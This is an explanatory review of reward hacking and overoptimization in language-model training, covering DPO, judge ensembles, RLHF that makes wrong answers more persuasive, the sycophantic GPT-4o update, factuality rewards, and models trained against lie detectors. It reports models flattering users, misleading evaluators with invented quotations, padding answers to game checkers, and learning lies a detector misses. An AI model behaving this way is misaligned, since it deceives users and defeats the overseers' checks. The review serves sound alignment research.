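DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and each model's win rate served as its gold score. As the models moved away from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. When the KL constraint was loose, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

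The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, deteriorated less. Gao and colleagues had found that the generator's size made little difference. It probably matters more under DPO because the same network also serves as the reward model.

DPO can go wrong in this way because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose each starts at 1%. If training lowers the better answer to 0.5% and the worse one to 0.05%, the loss improves, since the better answer is now ten times as likely as the other. But the 1.45% that the two answers lost has gone to answers that nobody compared. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this likelihood collapse. Fixed pairs therefore limit which of the judge's verdicts a generator learns from, but the generator can still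 produce answers that the judge has not seen.

Preferred answers can lose some probability without harm. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved while the preferred answers became less likely, and got worse only later. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that reduces this loss of probability and is more resistant to overoptimization, while performing about as well as DPO on standard tests.

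Length played a similar role to good words in spam. People often prefer longer answers, and weaker models relied more on this simple feature. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization, which suggests that the models had other features to exploit. These experiments did not train a generator on-policy against the same judge, so they cannot show whether more feedback makes evasion easier.

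### Ensembles of reward models

Combining several filters helped Salman and colleagues catch disguised text messages. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied the idea to reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the later training on preferences. Even then, generators learned to exploit similar mistakes made by all the members.

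Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such similarity costs. If m judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

m / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

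Disagreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. Suppose five judges all give a biography 0.9. It may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.4 and contain citations that inflate all five scores equally. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own random errors look like errors shared by the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside checks of different kinds, such as an exact verification program and a separate judge.

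Developers can also be more cautious than a plain average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of combining scores are special cases or approximations of

−β · log( average of e^(−r/β) )

where r is each judge's score and β is again the weight on the KL penalty. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.70. The formula gives 0.66 when β is 1 and 0.41 when β is 0.1, and it approaches the lowest score, 0.3, as β approaches zero. One sceptical judge can thus hold down the reward, but the formula cannot help if every judge is wrong in the same direction.

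*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the problem in an experiment on grade-school mathematics questions with known answers. The generator's reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the generator itself. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with more training while the average verdict continued to rise.

### Judges learned from fallible people

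Gao and colleagues treated the labels as correct and studied only how well the proxy predicted them. They pointed out that this omits another source of overoptimization, since people may prefer answers that merely look good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's judgments and can also learn their mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a language model with RLHF makes it better at fooling people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a reward model trained on judgments of such arguments or from one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, it wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed two very simple tests, which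 imitated how people check code.

The researchers then paid people to judge whether answers were correct, with a bonus for judging correctly. The 35 people who judged the reading questions could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed how often people judged them correct.

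| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues call these rates false positives, but a spam filter's equivalent is the share of spam it misses.)

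The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded real correctness, the model became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious flaws in the reading experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models did not receive the passages at all. Neither the generator nor its judge could usually determine which answer was right, so persuasiveness was the main thing left to reward. According to the critics' post on ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues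 replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work under such limits. Their paper had not mentioned this design choice.

The critics repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full passages, a newer generator and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it still did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but does not by itself explain why the original model got slightly worse.

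The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The measurements in the table still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but not that ordinary RLHF does so when the generator and judge have the information they need.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A released product later showed a similar gap between approval and quality. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The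 company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. It had first explained, as quoted by Willison (2025), that it focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

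The checks before release had the same weakness as an ensemble whose members share an error. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial measured much the same thing as the new reward. The automated tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

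Spammers evade filters on purpose, but nobody at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on intent. A reward model reduces many human standards to one number, and features such as length, politeness and agreement still affect that number. These features are easier to produce than better answers, so the model learns to produce them first.

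When people report spam, they help correct the filter, but people who received flattery from a model often liked it, so their ratings rewarded the model for it. A false but convincing answer is closer to flattery than to spam in this respect, because a user who believes it has no reason to complain.

### From general quality to factuality

True quality should also rise and then fall when a model is trained against a truthfulness judge, because the pattern comes from optimizing an imperfect learned score, whatever that score measures. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves with WebGPT, a system that answers questions using a web browser, and accuracy in the mathematics experiment also rose and then fell. The position of the peak cannot be carried over from these experiments because it depends on the proxy, its data and the training method. A developer who wants to stop at the peak therefore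 has to measure truth separately during training.

General quality can also fall without a rise in false claims, because an answer can get worse by becoming long-winded or flattering. And a gold model can score a false answer above a correct one. In the riddle experiment, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold curves therefore measure how far a proxy's scores depart from another model's scores, and cannot give the rate at which false claims increase.

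Unlike FActScore and VeriScore, none of these reward models looked up evidence. The two versions of the reading experiment suggest how much access to evidence could matter. When the passages were cut short, the generator was like a model asked about an obscure person it knows nothing about. The judge could not check its answer, so inventing a quotation was a good way to raise the score. When both could read the whole passage, the generator could choose the right answer and the judge could more easily reward it, and training made the generator more accurate.

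## Training on fact-checking rewards

The reading experiment suggested that training makes a generator more accurate when its judge has access to the evidence. Most questions people ask a chatbot come without a source passage, so a claim checker has to find the evidence itself.

Such checkers are in demand partly because training a model to reason can make its factual answers less accurate. Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, mainly through rewards for correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues tested two of them on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found the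 same tendency on three other tests. They examined 200 questions that R1 got wrong and V3 got right, and traced most of the mistakes to false steps in the reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer does not penalize.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a generator writes about a chemist: "She was born in Leeds in 1931, studied at Oxford and won two national prizes." A claim checker such as VeriScore splits this into four claims, covering her birthplace, birth year, university and prizes. If the documents it finds support three of the four, the answer's factual precision is 75%, which can serve as the reward.

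A mistake in splitting, searching or judging affects the reward. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe the weaknesses of a checker they used to train a medical language model. The small model that extracted claims found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers. A false claim that it overlooked cost the generator nothing. To save searches, the checker also reused an old verdict whenever a new claim matched or closely resembled one it had already checked, and eventually it handled about 80% of claims this way. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it could confuse two claims that differed only slightly in a drug's dose. The wrong dose could then receive the right dose's verdict again and again, and a generator can learn to exploit errors that repeat. (They relied on a later step, which groups similar claims, to limit the harm.)

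### What precision leaves out

Chen and colleagues built their reward from three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the evidence supports, so the first part is almost the same as factual precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, an answer that has 18 of its 20 claims supported and is rated above the reference model's answer earns 0.857 + 0.029 + 0.1, or about 0.99. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

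The reward has extra parts because precision alone is easy to satisfy. One correct fact gives the same precision as fifty correct facts, and a model can produce one much more reliably. Rewarding detail as well creates another loophole, because a model could score very well on both precision and detail by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

Something similar happened in an early experiment. When Chen and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to talk about immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but it contained only one fact about Wildes.

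They trained the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different combinations of the reward's parts to see what each part did. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so the original model's rate is 50% by definition.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
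|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Even with precision as the only reward, much of the improvement was real. Unsupported claims fell by more than half, from 22.1 to 10.1 per answer. If the generator had kept all 22.1 and only added supported claims, it would have needed about 51 supported claims per answer to reach a precision of 69.7%, but it had 30. The answers still became less helpful, and some of their facts had little to do with the question.

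The detail reward raised precision by another 4.8 points, but the number of unsupported claims also rose slightly. The gain seems to come entirely from the eight extra supported claims per answer. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the generator had added general statements that were correct but less relevant.

The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone. The original 8-billion-parameter model made the comparisons during training, so the generator was not simply learning GPT-4o's preferences. But when Chen and colleagues made the detail reward ten times as strong, the win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance reward.

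About half of the gain in precision came before Chen and colleagues used any of these rewards, when they trained the model to imitate the most precise of several sampled answers to each question. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer. On-policy training with the precision reward then raised both numbers, although they had warned that such a reward leads to shorter answers. The "+ 1" in the formula, which they included to avoid dividing by zero, may have helped, because an answer consisting of one true claim earns only 0.5, while one consisting of ten true claims earns 0.91.

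These experiments also offer a limited test of whether more feedback makes evasion easier. With DPO, which used a fixed set of preference pairs, the model reached 67.8% precision and a 37.8% win rate. With on-policy training on precision alone, which had continuous access to the judge, it reached 69.7% and 43.5%. Continuous access therefore did not make the loss of helpfulness worse. The two methods differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence against the prediction from spam filtering.

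There is equally weak support for the prediction that padding comes first. In on-policy training, answer length rose sharply at the start and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator first learned to add detail and later to make it more accurate and relevant. But we can't tell from length alone whether the early additions were padding.

### Dilution by trivial truths

Even if every verdict were correct, a precision reward would still have a weakness that Dou and colleagues call redundancy-induced dilution. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 4 of them are false, a false share of 20%. If the generator adds 20 trivial truths, such as that the heart pumps blood, the false share drops to 10%, but a patient who reads the answer still encounters all 4 errors.

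Diluting an answer with trivial truths closely resembles a good-word attack, which also leaves the bad content unchanged. But a spam filter gives credit for good words only because they are common in legitimate mail, whereas the trivial truths are true, and the checker is right about each one. The mistake is to treat the average of its verdicts as a measure of how far a reader can rely on the answer. Retraining helped spam filters resist known good words, but retraining a claim checker would not prevent dilution, because its verdicts are already correct.

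Each good word subtracts its full weight from a spam score, so a spammer with enough of them can cancel out any amount of suspicious content. But each added true claim lowers the share of false claims by less than the one before, and no number of them brings it to zero. If four of a response's 20 claims are false, it takes 20 added true claims to lower the false share from 20% to 10%, another 40 to reach 5%, and 380 in total to reach 1%. Deleting just one of the false claims lowers the share to 15.8%, about as much as adding five true ones.

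Deletion is therefore more efficient, but the generator must be able to tell, at least roughly, which claims are false. Padding works with any fact the generator can state correctly. It doesn't need to search for facts that the checker rates highly, whereas spammers needed thousands of test messages to find the most effective good words. A generator that can't tell its true claims from its false ones can do little except pad or say less.

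Dou and colleagues tried to prevent dilution by changing how the reward counts claims. They grouped claims with nearly the same meaning and counted each group once, so that repeating a truth in different words added nothing to the reward. They also weighted each claim by how closely it matched a sentence in the answer, hoping to make errors in central statements lower the reward more than errors in marginal ones. However, this compares the claim with the answer, not the question, so a trivial truth in its own sentence would match that sentence closely and get nearly full weight. The method should stop repetition, but it may not stop a model from padding its answer with a variety of trivial truths.

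They also worried about the opposite response, which they call penalty-induced conservatism, where the generator avoids penalties by giving short, cautious answers. To prevent this, they scaled the penalty for false claims according to how well the answer met a set of clinical criteria. The penalty was close to zero for answers that scored below 0.75 on those criteria and close to full strength above 0.95. In a comparison of training runs, a fixed penalty reduced false claims but greatly lowered the clinical score. The adjustable penalty reduced false claims about as much and lowered the score only slightly.

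The evidence refuted 2.45% of the finished model's claims, compared with 4.68% for a version trained without the factuality reward. The share of claims that the checker could not settle was also lower, at 2.07% compared with 3.64%. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the finished model scored 65.1 and the version without the reward scored 66.2.

Dou and colleagues measured these shares with a more careful version of the checker they had used for training. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and the checker ran a new search for each one. The improvement therefore does not depend on overlooked claims or reused verdicts, though it could still depend on flaws in how both versions search and judge. Dilution could also account for part of the fall, because the results are shares of all claims.

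Their clinical criteria changed during training too. An earlier model had learned to exploit fixed criteria with wordy answers and stock defensive phrases. For the new model, a program looked for hidden faults in high-scoring answers and drafted new criteria, which human experts then reviewed. Each new criterion was removed once answers stopped violating it, so an old fault could return unnoticed, as old spam could after SpamAssassin's developers removed some of their tests.

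### Credit only for answers without errors

Dilution stops working if an answer loses the whole reward for a single error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) uses a language model to compare each answer with documents from the web. Its "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The medical answer with four false claims would get 0 with or without its 20 trivial truths. Padding can only do harm, because every extra claim could be wrong. The spam filters without negative weights were similar in that they gave no credit for good words.

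Chen, Asai and colleagues compared this reward with several others on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The last column of the table is the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges how helpful answers are.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
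| On-policy, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| On-policy, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| On-policy, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the quality judge, which did not look anything up, made long answers less factual. In one example, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 when the researchers corrected a factual error. This fits the prediction that judges with outside evidence remain more reliable during training, but it is not a clean test because this judge graded overall quality rather than truth.

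VeriScore reduced unsupported claims nearly as much as the all-or-nothing reward did, but helpfulness dropped sharply. The generator had learned to write broad, trivially true statements. This comparison apparently left out the relevance reward that kept answers helpful in the earlier experiments with Llama, so it does not show that every reward based on precision reduces helpfulness.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried giving full credit for a precision of at least 50%, but the generator's answers still became less helpful. They also used the language model that had looked for contradictions to rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead, and the generator learned to exploit that model's bias toward certain styles.

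The all-or-nothing reward penalizes only contradictions, so an invented detail passes if none of the retrieved documents mentions the subject. The evaluation was stricter, because it counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination. It also used different language models from the ones used in training. Even by this standard, hallucinations became much rarer. In a test that asked for biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in unsupported claims.

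*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and hid the answer from the checker. The method applies to questions that come with a set of documents, and one language model plays three roles. The solver answers the question, the proposer turns the claims in that answer into separate questions, and the checker answers those questions using only the documents. Because the checker never sees the solver's answer, a confident tone or persuasive explanation in it cannot influence the check. The reward is 0 if all the checker's answers match the solver's claims, and −1 otherwise.

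Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on biomedical questions. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that took no part in the training, judged the results. On the FACTS Grounding benchmark, the share of answers it found fully supported by the source document rose from 57.09% to 85.23%. On three collections of general questions with known answers, average accuracy rose from 19.3% to 35.7%. This second gain is harder to explain as evasion, because the larger model only had to compare each answer with the correct one. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on the tests.

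They also compared all-or-nothing scoring with a penalty proportional to the share of wrong claims. All-or-nothing scoring averaged 61.3 across seven tests, and the proportional penalty averaged 55.5. However, they instructed the proposer to ask only about numbers, which left much unchecked. A wrong name could pass unnoticed, and an answer without any numbers gave the checker nothing to test.

All-or-nothing rewards are hard to earn with long answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has no errors 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. If each claim has a 70% chance, the figures are 2.8% and 0.08%. When every sampled answer fails, GRPO gives them all zero credit, so the generator learns nothing from the judge in that step.

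Li and Ng analysed this problem for training on correct final answers. If an answer succeeds with probability p, the average update is proportional to p, and its standard deviation is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

√( (1 − p) / p )

This is 1 when half the answers succeed and about 10 when one in a hundred does. To solve this, Li and Ng also judge each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence earns 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. Their method also reverses the usual credit where necessary, so that a false sentence becomes less likely even when it is part of a successful answer. The generator can then learn from almost every answer, but the reward is again an average and therefore open to dilution.

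### Saying less and declining to answer

A generator can avoid errors by making fewer claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the KL penalty was too weak, the generator earned the all-or-nothing reward with very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. Here the penalty not only limited the amount of training but also favoured removing doubtful claims from a normal answer over hardly answering at all, because removing those claims is a smaller change.

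Li and colleagues saw a version of the same shortcut, which they call "less said, less leaked". As training went on, the proposer asked fewer questions about each answer, which left fewer chances for a mismatch. The decline was steeper when training also updated the model in its role as checker. Telling the proposer to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

For short questions, the extreme form of saying less is "I don't know". Whether this pays depends on the rewards for a right answer (r), a refusal (a) and a wrong answer (w). If the generator's answer would be right with probability p, answering earns p · r + (1 − p) · w on average. That is better than refusing when

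p > (a − w) / (r − w)

Under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the threshold is zero, so the generator should always guess. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The threshold is then two-thirds, and a generator that is less sure than that should decline. (Their full reward also included points for format and for true claims in the reasoning.)

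The all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for a right answer and also for a refusal, so the threshold is 1. Answering never earns more than refusing, so only the KL penalty keeps the generator answering. Under the optimal policy, two responses with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they started with. A generator that usually answers a question correctly should therefore keep answering it, and one that usually gets it wrong should switch to refusing.

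This is roughly what happened to Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many about obscure subjects. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required the trained model to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost any knowledge and had mostly learned when to decline.

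In the experiment by Ren, Qiao and colleagues, refusals account for the entire improvement. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, and reported percentages that correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| After KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| After imitating example answers instead | 23 | 250 | 27 |

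KnowRL reduced wrong answers by 61 and increased refusals by 61, while the number of right answers stayed at five. The model trained to imitate example answers got more than four times as many right but also gave the most wrong answers. Which of the two a developer would choose therefore depends on whether they look only at the error rate or only at the number of right answers.

A model that stops giving wrong answers has become more truthful, so these refusals should not be called evasion. Before training, the model was wrong on 234 of the 239 questions it attempted, so refusing was nearly always the right choice. After training, it attempted 178 questions and got 173 wrong. The reward favoured answering only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds, so if anything, the model still refused too rarely.

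Refusing becomes a shortcut when the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Forcing the model to guess can distinguish this from real uncertainty, as the PopQA results show, whereas an error rate cannot. For long answers, the equivalent is to count the supported claims that remain. How many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one depends on how much harm the wrong one does. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a missing one if the patient can ask a doctor, while a wrong guess in a pub quiz is no worse than a blank.

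Unlike a spammer, a generator loses nothing by staying silent unless the developer penalizes silence. These experiments did so in several ways, including the relevance reward and the minimum number of questions.

### Checks by people and independent judges

The strongest evidence that training on fact-checking rewards can reduce false statements comes from an unusual use of a language model, described in *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Tencent, a Chinese internet company, uses the model to answer questions about what people have viewed and clicked on its platforms. The model reads a highly compressed version of each person's record, and it often made up details to fill the gaps. *KuaFu* trained it with a judge that could read the uncompressed record.

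The judge deducted 0.45 points for inventing something, 0.24 for a wrong date, 0.24 for faulty reasoning and 0.07 for saying something was absent when the record contained it. It added a bonus for completeness so that the model could not avoid errors by withholding information. Training used no KL penalty.

GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the judge used in training, scored the answers to 1,000 test questions. The share with inventions fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share that were fully correct rose from 56% to 90%. Completeness stayed at about 91%. Hui and colleagues also had another language model, Opus 4.8, assess the answers and had people check a subset. The measured drop in the share with inventions was 28.4 percentage points for the people, 29.0 for GPT-5.5 and 27.8 for Opus 4.8. If the model had learned to fool its judge, it would have had to fool all three by almost the same amount.

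One kind of error did become more common. The share of answers that wrongly reported something as absent rose by 1.5 percentage points according to GPT-5.5 and by 1.3 according to the people. This error carried the smallest deduction, less than a sixth of the deduction for an invention, so a model unsure whether a record mentions running shoes does better to say that it doesn't. Hui and colleagues accepted this trade-off in advance when they set the deductions to reflect how much harm each error does.

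The original record here contained everything needed to settle the question, and the judge could read more of it than the generator could. Few claim checkers have this advantage, because on open-ended questions the evidence is whatever a search happens to find. Hui and colleagues' result therefore shows how well this kind of training can work when the judge is well informed, but it provides little evidence about a generator that writes about obscure people.

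The evaluations are less independent for open-ended answers. Chen and colleagues measured precision with the original version of VeriScore, which used different language models from their faster training version but followed the same steps. If both versions accept loosely related web pages as support, for example, a generator could learn to make claims that such pages seem to support, and its measured precision would rise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that training fits the generator to the checker's quirks. Several teams using different checkers and evaluators all found large reductions, so these quirks are unlikely to explain most of the improvement, though they may still explain some of it.

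Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of the six models they compared would cost about $2,400.

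## Training on lie detectors and internal probes

Probes take much less compute to run than judges that search the web, but they are learned judges too, and a generator might learn to fool them. The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether this happens. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label training data, and some of the resulting models lied in over 85% of their answers. Prasad and colleagues used probe scores as a reward, and false claims fell by 58%.

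### Labelling with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave imagined a developer with two groups of labellers. The cheap ones prefer a deceptive answer if they don't notice the deception, and the expensive ones always notice it. The developer pays the expensive group to check a small sample, trains a lie detector on the results and gives the detector to the cheap group. Whenever the detector flags an answer, an expensive labeller judges it instead.

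To simulate this, language models wrote 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The relevant facts are always in the prompt, so the generator never has to say something false out of ignorance.

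The detector learned from 5% of the examples. A program then played the part of the labellers. It valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and picked the preferred answer in each pair at random, with these odds:

P(lie preferred) = e^R(lie) / ( e^R(lie) + e^R(truth) )

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper puts the second figure at 5%, which does not match its formula.)

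Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 58,500 of the labelled pairs. DPO used the pairs directly. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to score eight of the generator's answers to each prompt. The lie detector never scored the generator's answers during training, so under GRPO the generator could learn the detector's blind spots only through the reward model, which had learned them from the labels.

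With GRPO, the outcome flipped abruptly. When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of the lies in the training data, over 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When it caught more, the models were mostly honest. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models show the contrast:

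| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

These rates come from 100 test prompts per model. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and agreed with people 91% of the time. Before any training, Llama gave deceptive answers to 22% of the prompts, typically when someone in the background facts was forcing the assistant to lie or when the lie was trivial. DPO with a good detector therefore left the model about as honest as before, or somewhat more honest.

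### Why catching most lies was not enough

If the generator's lies were caught at the detector's average rate, t, a lie would receive an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the average reward for lying would be −0.1, so training should have made the generator stop lying. Instead it lied almost all the time, so it must have learned to produce the kinds of lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the detector used in labelling missed nearly all of these models' lies.

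The KL penalty could prevent this. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient, β, brought deception close to zero, while at values below 0.05 about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this shift toward lying at low β whenever a falsehood receives more reward than the truth. The penalty encouraged honesty here only because the reference model was mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that large developers would accept a strong penalty, since they train reasoning models with smaller and smaller values of β.

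With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. The formula does not predict this, because an undetected lie is still worth 2 however rare it is. Cundy and Gleave attribute the result to the reward model having too few examples of undetected lies to learn from. If the reward model doesn't learn to reward these lies, training can't steer the generator towards them. Of the 58,500 lies in the training pairs, a 70% detector misses about 17,500 and a 90% detector about 5,900.

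A more accurate reward model should therefore make honesty harder to achieve, and Cundy and Gleave found that it did. They trained a second reward model on the exact value of each answer, including whether the detector had caught the lie, instead of on noisy choices between pairs. By their estimate, the detector then had to catch about 75% of lies before GRPO produced a mostly honest model, up from about 60% with the ordinary reward model. (Elsewhere they put the ordinary threshold at 70 to 75%, so the size of the shift is uncertain.) Better reward models led to better answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels rewarded quality. Cundy and Gleave's labels rewarded undetected lies, so a more accurate reward model rewarded those lies more reliably.

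The reward model's accuracy does not fully explain the abrupt flip. When the detector caught 88% of lies, the improved reward model recognised about 35% of the lies it missed, and about a quarter of the generator's answers were deceptive. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model recognised about 55% of the missed lies, and about 90% of answers were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave thought this increase in recognition was too small to account for the jump in deception. The KL penalty may be part of the reason, because under the optimal policy the ratio of lies to truthful answers depends exponentially on the difference in their scores.

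DPO led to little evasion even when β was tiny. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, fewer than 10% of the DPO model's answers were deceptive at every value of β tested. With a detector that caught 82%, the labels favoured lies about 23% of the time, and the DPO model in the table lied 15% of the time. It had apparently learned how often the labels favoured lies, but not how to choose lies that would pass the detector, which the GRPO models could learn by trial and error.

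This is the clearest support so far for the prediction that more feedback makes evasion easier. Chen and colleagues compared the same two methods and found weak evidence against it, but their reward did not favour falsehood, so their generator could gain less reward by exploring. In Cundy and Gleave's comparison, both methods started from the same labels, but only GRPO used a separate reward model, which may have generalised from those labels in ways that DPO did not. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from exploration alone.

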